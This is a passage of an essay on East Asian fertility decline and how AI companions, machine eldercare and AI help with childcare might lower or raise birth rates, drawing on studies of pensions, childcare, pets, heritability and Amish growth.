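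Couples had postponed many of those weddings during the pandemic. Lee also finds that more couples had a second child, so newlyweds don't fully explain the rise. In 2025, higher birth rates among women aged 35 to 39 added 9,109 births, almost twice the number added by higher rates among women aged 30 to 34. That is consistent with couples having children they had put off, in which case the rise may not last. Lee thinks it is too early to say that the long decline has reversed.

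The statistics ministry also cites more positive attitudes towards having children. But marriages in September 2026 were 11.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, which the ministry attributes to the Chuseok holiday and to couples delaying registration because newlyweds will receive financial support from next year. Even after 27 months of rising births, deaths exceeded births by 4,705 that September, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026).

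### Why do so many people stay single or childless?

The usual explanations for South Korea's low fertility are expensive schooling, expensive city housing and women's unequal position at work and at home. *The relationship between changes in the korean fertility rate and policies* discusses all three, but high costs and low fertility can occur together without one causing the other.

Differences by education are more revealing. If careers were the main obstacle, the most educated women would marry least and have the fewest children, because they have the most income to lose. That was true of Korean women born in the 1960s. Among those born in the 1970s and later, however, women with a middling level of education have been more likely to marry and have children than women with the most or the least. The decline also happened within each educational group, so the rise in women going to university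 does not fully explain it.

Lost careers cannot easily explain why women with little education became less likely to marry. Men's job prospects may be part of the reason. Tan and colleagues write that temporary jobs have become more common among men in the region, while families still expect a husband to be the main earner. Women may struggle to find a partner who meets that standard. High house prices would make this harder if couples expect to have a home before marrying.

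Long working hours make it harder to meet a partner or look after a child. Tan and colleagues report that up to 12 hours of overtime a week is common in these societies, and contrast this with France's standard 35-hour week. Unequal housework gives women another reason to avoid marriage, and Doepke and colleagues found lower fertility in rich countries where fathers do little childcare. These conditions may help explain why fertility is lower in Seoul than in Helsinki. They explain falls over time less well, since fertility has also declined recently in the Nordic countries.

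Hostility between young men and women, often over feminism or men's compulsory military service, is now common in South Korean politics. It could put some people off dating, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of low fertility. South Korea's TFR fell below 1.3 in 2001, long before the online arguments of the past decade. Singapore and Taiwan have comparable rates, though gender conflict is less prominent there.

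Governments in the region once tried to lower births. South Korea distributed contraceptives and ran campaigns for smaller families in the 1960s, and Singapore told couples to "Stop at Two" in the 1970s. These policies may help explain the early part of the decline, which happened mainly within marriage. They are a poor explanation for the later part, which came mainly from fewer marriages and continued after governments began trying to raise births. China allowed all couples to have two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births continued to fall. The old campaigns may still have had a lasting effect by making small families normal.

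### What did public spending achieve?

South Korea's first plan to raise the birth rate budgeted 8.93 trillion won for 2006 to 2010. In 2022, the government spent about 51.7 trillion won ($37.4 billion), according to *Differences in Marital Satisfaction and Intention for Subsequent Childbirth by Latent Profile*. The total fertility rate that year was 0.78 children per woman.

With about 249,000 births in 2022, the budget came to roughly 208 million won, or $150,000, per baby. Tan and colleagues cite an estimate that Korean families get far less, between 35 and 50 million won ($25,000 to $36,000) in support from a child's birth to the age of seven. The budget also covered programmes for employment, housing and education, so the total is weak evidence of what would happen if parents received $150,000 in cash.

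Spending rose while births fell, but births might have fallen further without it. In Taiwan, births within marriage rose in the 2010s. Help for married couples may have contributed, but the rise could also have happened because couples who did not want children had stopped marrying.

Tan and colleagues argue that governments have aimed their policies at the wrong people. Childcare, parental leave and baby bonuses mainly help married couples, but the recent decline in fertility comes mainly from people who have not married. Some policies also exclude unmarried parents, who in Singapore have had less access than married parents to public housing, tax relief and cash gifts for babies.

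Governments may not be able to persuade people to marry, however. Singapore has tried since 1984, when it set up a Social Development Unit to help single graduates meet, and has also helped couples buy homes early. Its resident total fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025. Singlehood has recently risen most among women aged 25 to 29 and men aged 30 to 34, according to the South China Morning Post's *Fewer children, more singles in Singapore, new data shows* (2026).

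If the ministry is right about South Korea's September figures, money can change when people register a marriage. But delaying paperwork to collect a payment is much easier than finding a spouse. If the new support also leads to more marriages, the total should stay higher after the postponed registrations have gone through.

### AI companions came too late to be the cause

AI companions cannot have caused the low fertility and low marriage rates that South Korea already had when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then, the country's total fertility rate had been below 1.3 for 21 years, and half of Korean women in their early thirties were unmarried.

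South Korea's births have also risen while AI companions have been spreading. That is weak evidence that companions are harmless, because any effect on births would take years to appear. Lee notes that a change in marriage rates affects births about two years later, and most couples know each other for some time before they marry. If a Korean who started using an AI companion in 2024 never met the person she would have married in 2027, the lost birth might not affect the statistics until 2029. A drop in new couples and marriages would be an earlier sign.

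East Asia shows that a rich and peaceful society can start to shrink because of private decisions. Japan and South Korea have more deaths than births, without a war, a famine or a ban on having children. An AI companion would not need to use coercion to deepen such a decline.

But the people making these decisions have not always got what they wanted. Tan and colleagues report that most unmarried people in the region still intend to marry and have children, although a growing number intend to stay childless. Someone who wants a family but cannot find a partner or afford a home has chosen freely only in a limited sense.

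### Does dependence on marriage make the region more vulnerable?

Anything that discourages marriage lowers births more in countries where nearly all births happen within marriage. If high wedding costs stopped some couples in South Korea from marrying, most of them would probably have no children, whereas most such couples in France could live together and have children anyway.

An AI partner that kept those 20 people from becoming couples would have a similar effect in South Korea and France, because two people who never get together do not have children in either country. South Korea would be more vulnerable if the AI only weakened a relationship. A couple who stayed together but felt less ready to commit might still have a child in France, where marriage is optional for parents.

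This difference could shrink. Higher birth rates among unmarried women added 2,679 births in South Korea in 2024, equal to nearly a third of the net increase for women aged 25 to 44. If births outside marriage become more acceptable, a fall in marriage will reduce births less than it used to.

### Virtual partners in the region

Simulated romance was popular in East Asia before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. In 2009 the Japanese company Konami released *LovePlus*, a handheld console game in which the player dates one of three schoolgirls. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, the service that Hendrycks described as a digital girlfriend, in China in 2014. Many newer products target women. In *Love and Deepspace*, a Chinese game released in January 2024, the player is a woman courted by several handsome men. American companion apps more often advertise girlfriends to men.

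China has more single men than single women, so the effect of AI companions on births there could depend greatly on whether the users are men or women. In a town with 110 single men and 100 single women who all want to marry, at most 100 couples can form, so at least 10 men will stay single. If those 10 men turn to AI girlfriends, the town loses no marriages. If 10 of the women choose AI boyfriends over marriage, at most 90 couples can form. An app for women could therefore prevent more marriages than an equally popular app for men.

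The effect would be smaller if the women who used such apps had already decided against marriage. A woman who rejects the marriage package may enjoy a fictional boyfriend because the relationship involves no in-laws or housework. To find out which came first, researchers would need to ask single people about marriage before any of them used a virtual partner, then see whether those who started using one changed their minds more often than similar people who didn't.

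For now, the use of virtual partners in East Asia looks more like a consequence of being single than a cause. Marriage was already in decline before *LovePlus* and had fallen much further by the time of *Love and Deepspace*. This decline has also given the makers of AI companions many potential customers. People who turn to these products because they are single could still become less likely to look for a partner, and even a small effect would add up across millions of users.

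## Would AI caregiving lead to fewer children or more?

AI systems could also change birth rates without becoming anyone's partner, by taking over some of the care people give one another. Machine care in old age could weaken one reason for having children, while help with laundry and night feeds might encourage parents to have another child. A virtual child might satisfy someone's longing to look after a child, or it might make them want a real one.

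### Pensions and support in old age

Some people have children partly so that someone will support and care for them in old age, which economists call the old-age security motive. According to *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility* (Rossi and Godard, 2019), this motive matters only if parents have no better way to provide for their old age and more children bring more support. A reliable pension removes the first condition, so it should lead people to have fewer children.

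Rossi and Godard tested this using Namibia's pension reform. Under apartheid, the state paid white pensioners 382 rands a month and the least favoured Black ethnic groups 55 rands, and many Black people never received what they were owed. After independence, a 1992 law gave every resident over 60 the right to the same pension. From 1996, a private company delivered the cash in vans and identified pensioners by their fingerprints. Coverage rose from about half of eligible people in 1993–94 to 88 per cent in 1998, and the new pension was three times the poverty line.

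Everyone ended up with the same pension, so those who had started with the least gained the most. Rossi and Godard grouped Black women by region and ethnicity, then compared births in the groups that had started with poor pensions and those that had started with better ones. Before the reform, women in the groups with poor pensions had more children, especially after the age of 30. The gap began to close when the government announced the reform and disappeared within a decade, mainly because these women had their last child at a younger age. Their ideal family size also fell. Growing wealth and the move to towns are unlikely explanations, because the areas with poor pensions were falling further behind in both.

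Rossi and Godard estimate that women had about one child fewer when coverage rose from roughly a third of older people to half and benefits rose from 1 to 1.2 times the poverty line. Further increases had no detectable effect.

A simple model explains why the effect might fade. Suppose that each child has a chance s of supporting their parents, that one supportive child is enough, and that a pension arrives with probability p. Parents with n children then face this risk of destitution:

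(1 − s)ⁿ × (1 − p)

If s is 0.3 and there is no pension, parents need seven children to bring the risk down to 10 per cent or less. If they have an even chance of a pension, they need five. Once the chance of a pension reaches 90 per cent, they need none, though they may want children for other reasons.

In Brazil, most rural workers had no access to a state pension until 1991, when the government gave them the same benefits as urban workers. In *Pensions and Fertility*, Danzer and Zyska compared rural women with urban women, whose pensions hardly changed. In the short run, the reform lowered a rural woman's chance of having a baby in a given year by 8 per cent. The whole effect came from women aged 30 to 44, whose chance fell by 24 per cent. The effect was strongest among women who already had several children and among mothers of sons, who usually inherit the family's land.

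Danzer and Zyska estimate that the reform lowered completed family size by 1.3 children within 20 years. This long-run estimate is less certain than the short-run one because birth rates had begun to fall decades earlier in Brazil's cities than in the countryside, so rural women may partly have been catching up. Danzer and Zyska did check other explanations, including changes in education and child mortality.

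### Would machine care matter where people already have pensions?

The Namibian result suggests that machine care would lower births much less in a country where nearly everyone already has an adequate pension. Pensions in Brazil also mostly prevented births to women who already had several children. Few women in South Korea or Italy have a third or fourth child, so machine care could prevent few such births there.

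However, a pension provides only money, and an 85-year-old may also need someone to help her out of bed or notice that she has stopped eating. People in rich countries may still count on their children for this kind of help, or for company. If so, machines that provided either could weaken a motive for having children that pensions have left intact.

The closest evidence from a rich country comes from Italy, which cut some people's future pensions in the 1990s. Danzer and Zyska cite research by Francesco Billari and Vincenzo Galasso suggesting that people who faced lower pensions went on to have more children. This implies that the old-age security motive can survive in a rich country, but the result is again about money rather than nursing or company.

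People would also have to trust the machines decades in advance. Rossi and Godard think Namibians responded quickly partly because their pension system was already decades old and the rule of law was fairly strong. A 30-year-old who decides against a child because she expects a robot to nurse her at 80 is relying on a product that does not exist yet and a company that may not last.

Machine care for older people could also raise births by relieving their adult children. A couple who expect to nurse an ageing parent may doubt that they can raise a baby as well. Among Japanese couples in which the husband was born after 1946, those with a higher estimated chance of having to nurse a parent were more likely to be childless. But the estimate depended only on each partner's number of siblings, and people from small families may want small families themselves. Korn and Wrede (2012), who studied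 elder care, births and women's work in Europe, likewise describe two opposing effects.

### Do care robots replace human carers?

In Japanese nursing homes, robots have so far supported staff more than they have replaced them. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used regional differences in robot subsidies to help separate the effect of robots from that of good management, since well-run homes may be more likely to buy them. Homes that adopted robots found it easier to keep staff, and they employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

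An earlier version of the paper by Eggleston and colleagues also found that regular nurses' monthly wages fell. They consider this consistent with lighter work, but it could also mean that the nurses had less bargaining power because they were needed less.

The effect on residents depended on the type of robot. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers. Staff spent more of their time on tasks that need a human touch. But Lee and colleagues also found more falls in homes with mobility robots, which help residents with daily physical activities.

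Older people in these homes still depend on human carers, so the robots are not yet an alternative to having children who can help. But the robots could indirectly weaken the motive to have children for security in old age, by making paid human care easier to find.

### Help with raising children

Childcare and housework take up time, which is a large part of the price of a child in Becker's model. The couple in the earlier example stop at two because a third child would cost $500 a week, including 15 hours of their time at $20 an hour, but add only 400 points of satisfaction. If machines saved them 6 of those hours at no charge, the price would fall to $380 ($200 in other costs plus $180 for the remaining 9 hours), and they would have the third child.

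AI might also make their free time more enjoyable. If everything else they enjoy became 30 per cent better, having a child would mean giving up 380 × 1.3 = 494 points, and they would stop at two again. If their free time improved but they had no help from AI, they would have only one. The net effect therefore depends on how much time AI saves parents and how much more enjoyable it makes their free time.

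Public childcare is the best-tested way of saving parents time. Japan increased the number of places in public childcare centres by about 70 per cent between 1990 and 2020, faster in some municipalities than in others. Fukai and Toriyabe (2025), in *Balancing family and career*, used these differences to estimate that the expansion raised the total fertility rate by 0.097. First births accounted for 53 per cent of the increase, so childcare seems to have reduced childlessness as well as made families larger. The effect was larger among university graduates, who usually lose more income if they stop work.

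A gain of 0.097 children per woman would more than offset the loss of 0.03 in the milder of the two invented scenarios for AI partners, but would offset less than half of the 0.225 lost in the other.

The effect in Japan is small compared with other findings in this research. The economist Emily Oster, summarising a review of the evidence, reports that each extra percentage point of childcare coverage raises births by between 0.2 and 1 per cent. At that rate, Japan's increase from 21 childcare places per 100 young children in 1990 to 53 in 2020 would have raised births by between 6 and 32 per cent. Fukai and Toriyabe estimate that it raised them by 6.5 per cent.

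AI would need to do much more than entertain a child to have a similar effect. A childcare centre frees a parent for a whole working day, while a talking toy might free half an hour, with the parent still in the next room. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, the pronatalist researcher Daniel Hess writes that no robot can replace a human babysitter, even though AI can solve mathematical problems that no one had solved before. He attributes this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers perform well on reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old.

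Even machines that save time at home may not raise births. *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?* (Bailey and Collins, 2011) found no support for the theory that washing machines and other appliances caused the American baby boom by making large families less work. Between 1940 and 1960, birth rates were lower in counties where more homes had electricity and modern appliances, and they rose less where appliances spread faster. The Amish, who strictly limit household technology, had a baby boom at about the same time.

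Bailey and Collins suggest that people may use better household technology to produce other things at home instead of having more children. A family with a washing machine might wear cleaner clothes rather than have a third child. Similarly, parents with an AI tutor might expect more of each child's education rather than have another child.

Remote work, which cuts commuting and lets parents fit work around their children, offers more encouraging evidence. In *Work from Home and Fertility*, Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how permanently gaining or losing the option to work from home would affect their family plans. Among women aged 20 to 39, gaining the option raised the planned number of children by 0.15, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. Births also rose by 4.5 per cent for every 10-point rise in the share of remote jobs advertised in a woman's occupation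 and state. If remote work caused that rise, it added 68,000 US births in 2024, or a little under 2 per cent of the total.

In the same research, which covers almost 40 countries, women have an estimated 0.32 more children over their lifetimes when both partners work from home at least one day a week than when neither does (King's College London, *Could working from home help reverse declining birth rates?*, 2026). That figure probably overstates the effect, since people who want children may look for jobs they can do from home.

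### Are pets a substitute for children, or practice for them?

People might also use AI to satisfy a wish to look after someone. Pets are a useful comparison because many owners treat them as family. In 2022, Pope Francis complained that dogs and cats were taking the place of children.

*Cats, Dogs, and Babies* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by linking Taiwan's pet register to tax records for 23 million people. After adjusting for age, income, marriage and other differences, it found that parents were 0.9 percentage points more likely than other people to own a dog, but 0.5 points less likely to own a cat.

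After getting a dog, people became about 33 per cent more likely to have a baby than people who got a dog later. The increase appeared only among people who had no children yet. Chen and colleagues suggest that a dog can serve as a "practice child", letting a couple find out how well they share responsibility and routine.

They describe this comparison as descriptive, since people choose when to get a dog. In their data, marriage rates among people who got a dog had begun to diverge from the comparison group's well before the dog arrived. Many couples may have bought a dog because they were already settling down, in which case they would have had the baby anyway.

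Chen and colleagues also found that after Taiwanese counties introduced or raised cash bonuses for new parents, the share of people who registered a new dog rose from 0.33 to about 0.40 per cent a year, a 21 per cent increase that faded within a few years. If pets replace children, making children cheaper should have reduced the number of new dogs.

The bonuses seem unlikely to have caused such a large rise. About 200,000 babies a year were born in Taiwan at the time, so fewer than 2 per cent of people became parents in any one year. Even if the bonuses raised births by 5 per cent, the additional parents would be less than 0.09 per cent of the population. Nearly all of them would have had to get a dog to explain the increase. Yet Chen and colleagues found that people became much less likely to get a dog after having a baby. Couples planning a child might have bought a dog first, but the rise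 may also have had another cause.

Pets may replace family members at other stages of life. Taiwanese people were more likely to get a dog after the death of a spouse or a child. *The Link Between Companion Dogs, Human Fertility Rates, and Social Networks*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, proposes that dogs fill a gap in people's lives that falling birth rates have helped to create. If so, low fertility makes pets more important, rather than pets causing low fertility.

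A virtual child might have a different effect from a dog. A dog needs feeding and walking even when its owners are tired, which may be why it prepares them for a baby. A virtual child that its owners can switch off at bedtime would teach them less about being parents, but it might still satisfy some of their wish to care for someone.

### Will AI companions raise the birth rate?

Elon Musk, whose company xAI sells AI companions, has predicted that they will raise the birth rate. Futurism's *If Elon Musk Is So Concerned About Falling Birthrates* accuses him of hypocrisy and argues that products like Ani, a flirtatious anime character whom users can persuade to undress, will keep people from forming the relationships that lead to children. Neither view is based on data about births.

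Companions might raise births by giving shy people the confidence to date, as Sotala hoped. They might also change how many children people want. Hess quotes Justine Moore, who wrote on X that ChatGPT was winning young women over to having children, but the post is not evidence that any of them had children. Brazil's soap operas suggest that fictional characters can influence family size, and a companion that spoke warmly of large families might raise births instead of lowering them.

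The company would have to want that outcome. xAI charges $30 to $300 a month for its paid plans, and a user who leaves Ani for a human partner may cancel. A companion that helped a married couple decide to have a baby would not create the same conflict of interest.

The evidence from childcare and remote work is about saving parents time, so it does not support Musk's prediction. A robot that cleaned the kitchen might raise births while an AI girlfriend lowered them. Hess, who would welcome more births, thinks AI is more likely to reduce them.

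| How AI could affect births | Expected effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines support older people who have poor pensions or none | Fewer births | Good evidence from pensions in Namibia and Brazil, but not from machines |
| Machines care for older people who already have good pensions | Slightly fewer births, or no change | Weak: pension cuts in Italy suggest that the motive survives |
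| Machines relieve adults of nursing their parents | More births | Weak: a correlation among Japanese couples |
| Machines save parents time | More births | Moderate for childcare places, weaker for remote work; household appliances did not raise births |
| Virtual children or pets satisfy the wish to care | Fewer births | Weak: cat owners are less likely to have children, but dog owners are more likely to |
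| Virtual children or pets serve as practice | More births | Weak: births rise after people get a dog, but they may already have been settling down |
| Companions encourage people to date or have children | More births | Very weak: predictions and anecdotes |

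## How fast could human numbers fall, and what would stop the fall?

A drop in births that looks small in any one year adds up if it lasts, because each generation of parents is smaller than the one before. How fast the population falls depends on how far the total fertility rate stays below the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman.

### How births shrink

If the TFR stays at T and nobody migrates, each generation has about T ÷ 2.1 times as many births as the last. At a TFR of 1.6 the ratio is 0.76, so 1,000 births become 762 a generation later, then 580, then 442. The number of generations that births take to fall to a tenth is:

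n = ln 10 ÷ ln(2.1 ÷ T)

| TFR | Births compared with the previous generation | Generations to fall to a tenth | Years, at 30 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 14.9 | 448 |
| 1.6 | 0.76 | 8.5 | 254 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 4.1 | 123 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 2.2 | 67 |

South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75.

Small differences in family size can greatly change how fast a population shrinks. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) give the example of nine women, of whom one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. They average 1.67 children. If three of the women with two or more children had each stopped one child earlier, the average would be 1.33, and births would fall to a tenth in about 150 years instead of 300. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick similarly write that, because children come in whole numbers, it takes very little to move a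 generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3.

### Why the population falls later

A population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate drops below replacement. Suppose everyone in a country lives to 90, past growth has left more young people than old, and the TFR is 1.6 from now on. The figures are in millions.

| Years from now | Under 30 | 30–59 | 60–89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
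| 0 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 280 |
| 30 | 91 | 120 | 100 | 311 |
| 60 | 70 | 91 | 120 | 281 |
| 90 | 53 | 70 | 91 | 214 |
| 120 | 40 | 53 | 70 | 163 |

Births start falling at once, but the population rises for 30 years because large younger generations replace a small generation of old people. The country returns to its original size only after 60 years. The population then shrinks as fast as births do, by 24 per cent a generation. Demographers call this delay population momentum. It also works in the other direction. If the birth rate recovered after 90 years, the population would keep falling for a while because there would be few potential parents left.

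The world is at an early stage of the same sequence. According to Geruso and Spears, annual births peaked in 2014, but the population is still growing.

### Adding AI companions

The earlier estimate of births lost to AI partners has a more general form:

T′ = T × (1 − s × c)

T′ is the new TFR, s is the share of women who settle for a companion, and c is the number of births each of these women would otherwise have had, as a fraction of the average woman's. If companions attract only women who would have stayed childless, c is zero and the TFR does not change. A man who settles for a companion affects the TFR only if a woman has fewer children as a result.

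If the TFR starts at 1.6, 20 per cent of women settle for a companion and c is 0.5, the TFR falls to 1.44. Births then fall to a tenth of their initial level in 183 years instead of 254. The table gives the result for other values, all of them illustrative.

| Share who settle (s) | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | TFR 1.58, 245 years | TFR 1.56, 232 years | TFR 1.54, 221 years |
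| 20% | TFR 1.54, 221 years | TFR 1.44, 183 years | TFR 1.34, 155 years |
| 50% | TFR 1.44, 183 years | TFR 1.20, 123 years | TFR 0.96, 88 years |

Smartphones offer a rough comparison. The US TFR fell from 2.12 in 2007 to 1.62 in 2023. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that phones caused 43 per cent of the fall in children per adult. If the same share applies to the TFR, it would have been about 1.84 in 2023 without phones. Companions would need an s × c of about 0.12 to have the same effect, slightly more than in the middle cell of the table. That figure is closer to a high estimate of the effect of phones than to a forecast for companions.

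Even if companions reduced births by the same proportion everywhere, they could change the long-run path of a country near replacement much more than that of South Korea, which is already shrinking quickly. Where the TFR is 0.75, a 10 per cent cut in births reduces the time the population takes to fall to a tenth of its size from 67 years to 61. Where the TFR is 2.0, the same cut reduces that time from about 1,400 years to 450. A country with a TFR of 2.25 would go from slow growth to slow decline.

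### What the projections show

World population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100, according to the UN's current (2024) projections, cited in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The UN gives an 80 per cent chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick instead expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris reports.

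Much of the disagreement is about whether very low birth rates will recover. The UN's projections include a partial rebound in low-fertility countries. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* quotes the justification, which is that gender equality and opportunities for young families will keep improving. Fernández-Villaverde thinks the assumed rebound makes little sense. He and Norrick expect only a small one, as women have children they had postponed. They guess that the total fertility rate will in the long run be near 1 in East Asia, about 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe.

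Most of the decline would happen after 2100, but few projections go that far. The newest come from Samir KC of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) reports that in his central scenario, where the TFR settles at 1.75, the population peaks around 2080 and falls by only 2.4 per cent by 2100, then by another 58 per cent by 2300, to about 4.2 billion. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, mainly because they assume different birth rates.

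*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the UN's figures to 2100 and then assumes that every country moves gradually towards the same total fertility rate. If that rate were 1.2, as in East Asia, the world's population would fall to 1 billion by 2340 and 500 million by 2380. At 1.5, it would reach those levels by 2400 and 2470. At 1.2, there would also be 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. A society that old would have a strong reason to use machine care.

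Spears and colleagues also asked what would happen if the birth rate later recovered to replacement. The population would settle at about 8 billion if the recovery began in 2125, but at between 2 and 4 billion if it began in 2175, depending on how low the birth rate had fallen first. A technology that delayed the recovery by 50 years could therefore leave the world with less than half as many people, even if it then stopped affecting births.

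These projections show what follows from a given birth rate, and Spears and colleagues warn that their method can't describe what would happen at very small population sizes. Geruso and Spears worry that a disaster could more easily wipe out a population of a few million, or a few hundred million. They don't expect the projected decline to continue until the last couple has one child.

### Would low birth rates correct themselves?

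In their book *After the Spike* (2025) and a related article, Geruso and Spears argue against assuming that births would rise once a shortage of people became obvious. A country's average family size results from couples' separate choices, and a couple who stop at one child have no reason to have another just because their neighbours also stopped at one. Japan's TFR has been below replacement for about 50 years, with no sign that anything is pushing it back up.

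The historical record supports them so far. Geruso and Spears count 24 countries where cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9, and no later generation in any of them has averaged as many as 2.1 children. Even coercion did not produce a lasting recovery in Romania. Banning abortion and making modern contraception almost impossible to get briefly raised the total fertility rate there, but did not change how many children women had over their lives.

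However, the 24 countries are weaker evidence than they seem. They have had low birth rates for only two or three generations and shared many of the same technologies and ideas during that time, so they aren't 24 independent tests. The baby boom after the Second World War also shows that birth rates can rise a long way when circumstances change, although it was a response to unusual conditions and did not last.

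Markets might partly counteract the decline. In a shrinking country, homes should become cheaper, which would help young renters start families but make owners poorer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider the overall effect unclear, and conclude that nothing in an economy pushes the total fertility rate back to 2.1 children per woman.

Society may even adapt in ways that keep births low, which the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues have called a "low fertility trap". Once small families are normal, people build their careers, homes and expectations around them. AI companions could contribute to such a trap by making it easier to stay single.

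### Do people who want children inherit the future?

Natural selection is the main reason to expect a recovery. People who resist substitutes for family life will have more children than people who don't. If their children resemble them in this, each generation will contain a larger share of people who want families, until births rise again.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this process to the UN's method. They used a standard equation from evolutionary biology:

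change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average family size from a child's point of view. Heritability, h², is the share of variation in family size that comes from genes. Twin and family studies mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

θ is larger than f because big families contribute more children. The nine women in the earlier example have 15 children: two only children, ten who have one sibling and three who have two. The average child therefore comes from a family of (2 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 3 × 3) ÷ 15 = 2.07 children, although the average woman has 1.67. With a heritability of 0.3, births would rise by 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 children per woman in the next generation.

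Collins and Page get a faster rise because they assume family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Then θ = (f + f²) ÷ f = f + 1, so the gap is always 1, and births rise by 0.3 children per woman each generation. A country with a TFR of 1.6 would be back at replacement in about 50 years. In their central projection, the world's TFR at the end of the century is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and the population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Selection would work more slowly if most families had close to two children, as in the example.

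Actual birth rates have fallen. The median TFR among the 38 members of the OECD was 1.71 in 2007 and 1.44 in 2023, by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's figures. Collins (2013), in *Fertility is going to go up*, expected a rise, arguing that a recent increase in rich countries was the start of a broad one towards levels above replacement. Selection may still have pushed fertility up, but culture can change much faster than genes. At 0.3 children per generation, selection would have added 0.16 from 2007 to 2023, so other influences, including delayed births, would have lowered the rate by 0.43.

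The economist Robin Hanson raised this difficulty in *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias. A co-author of the 2018 paper replied there that heritability acts against the decline, and accepted that it was fair to ask whether it would bring births back above replacement.

Children can also inherit a way of life without inheriting genes for it, as in a religious community. For such a group to keep growing without converts, two things must be true. Its members must have more children than they need to replace themselves, and enough of those children must stay. If women in the group average F children and a share k of the children keep its habits, the group grows only if:

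(F ÷ 2.1) × k > 1

To avoid shrinking, a group that averages six children needs to keep only 35 per cent of them, while one that averages 2.5 needs to keep 84 per cent. Geruso and Spears think most groups won't keep enough, because high fertility once meant six children and now often means 2.5, and because many children don't live as their parents did. They cite an estimate by the economist Tom Vogl that where the total fertility rate is under 3, differences in family size across the population raise it by an average of only 4 per cent, which would lift a rate of 1.6 to about 1.66.

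Selection against susceptibility to companions in particular would be slower still if children only partly resembled their parents in this trait. Suppose 20 per cent of people are susceptible and have half as many children as they otherwise would, while everyone else is unaffected.

| Generation | TFR if children always take after their parents | TFR if selection is 30% as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
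| 2 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.50 |

Even in the first case, the TFR rises only towards 1.6, the rate before companions arrived. For it to reach 2.1, selection would also have to favour people who have children despite whatever else lowers births, such as demanding careers or expensive schooling. Companions will keep improving, so the grandchildren of people who resisted a chatbot may not be able to resist one with a face and a voice.

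### The Amish

The Amish are the best-known example of a group that might grow while others shrink. They are a Christian community, mostly in the United States, that restricts modern technology. In *Amish fertility in the United States* (2025), Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff compared census survey data with the community's own registries and found a TFR of just over six in both. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) estimates that there were 410,955 Amish in North America in June 2025, 10,045 more than a year earlier. Almost all the growth since 2000 has come from births, according to Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025).

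That is growth of 2.5 per cent a year, which doubles a population every 28 years. If it continued, there would be 1 billion Amish in about 315 years, around 2340. Spears and colleagues project that, with a TFR of 1.2, the world's population would fall to 1 billion at about the same time. A single small group could therefore, in theory, keep the human population from falling to zero.

But the Amish would have to maintain their birth rate and keep their children in the community for ten more generations. At half the growth rate, they would need about 630 years to reach 1 billion. Simulations by Warren, cited by Geruso and Spears, similarly suggest that a small high-fertility group would need around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. Geruso and Spears also doubt that a group could keep its discipline as it grew from a small community to hundreds of millions of people.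 By then it would need far more farmland, or different jobs.

Daniel Hess, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, says that the Amish groups with the highest fertility avoid phones completely, and cites research by Stone and colleagues in support. This is weak evidence that phones lower births. Stone and colleagues used the lack of a household telephone, along with farming and speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, to identify which survey respondents were likely to be Amish. Households without a phone may have more children partly because they are more likely to be Amish, or because they belong to stricter churches.

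Religion, early marriage and farm life could all explain why Amish families are large, even if avoiding phones has no effect. Shetler and Anderson studied a single Amish settlement in Ohio and found that birth patterns varied with where people lived and with their religious identity. The Amish do show that a community can refuse a technology together and still thrive, which is harder for one person whose friends all use it.

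### Longer lives and artificial wombs

Longer lives would delay the fall in population without changing the fall in births. If people lived to 120 instead of 90, more generations would be alive at once, so the population would be larger at any given time. But with a TFR of 1.6, each generation would still be 24 per cent smaller than the last. Spears and colleagues already assume that life expectancy eventually reaches 100, and raising it to 120 barely changes their results. Longer lives would stop the decline only if most deaths were eliminated.

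Longer fertility could slow the fall by letting women have children later. At 1.6 children per woman, births would take about 250 years to fall to a tenth of their starting level if women had children at an average age of 30, and about 340 years if the average age were 40.

Artificial wombs would help people who want a child but can't carry one, and would spare others a pregnancy, but they would not provide the 18 years of care that follow. A couple who stop at one child because of their careers or the cost of housing would have little use for an artificial womb. Births could rise a great deal if machines also raised the children, but parents might not want that, and a government that raised children this way without parents would be adopting a very different idea of family.

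### Comparison with the speed of AI progress

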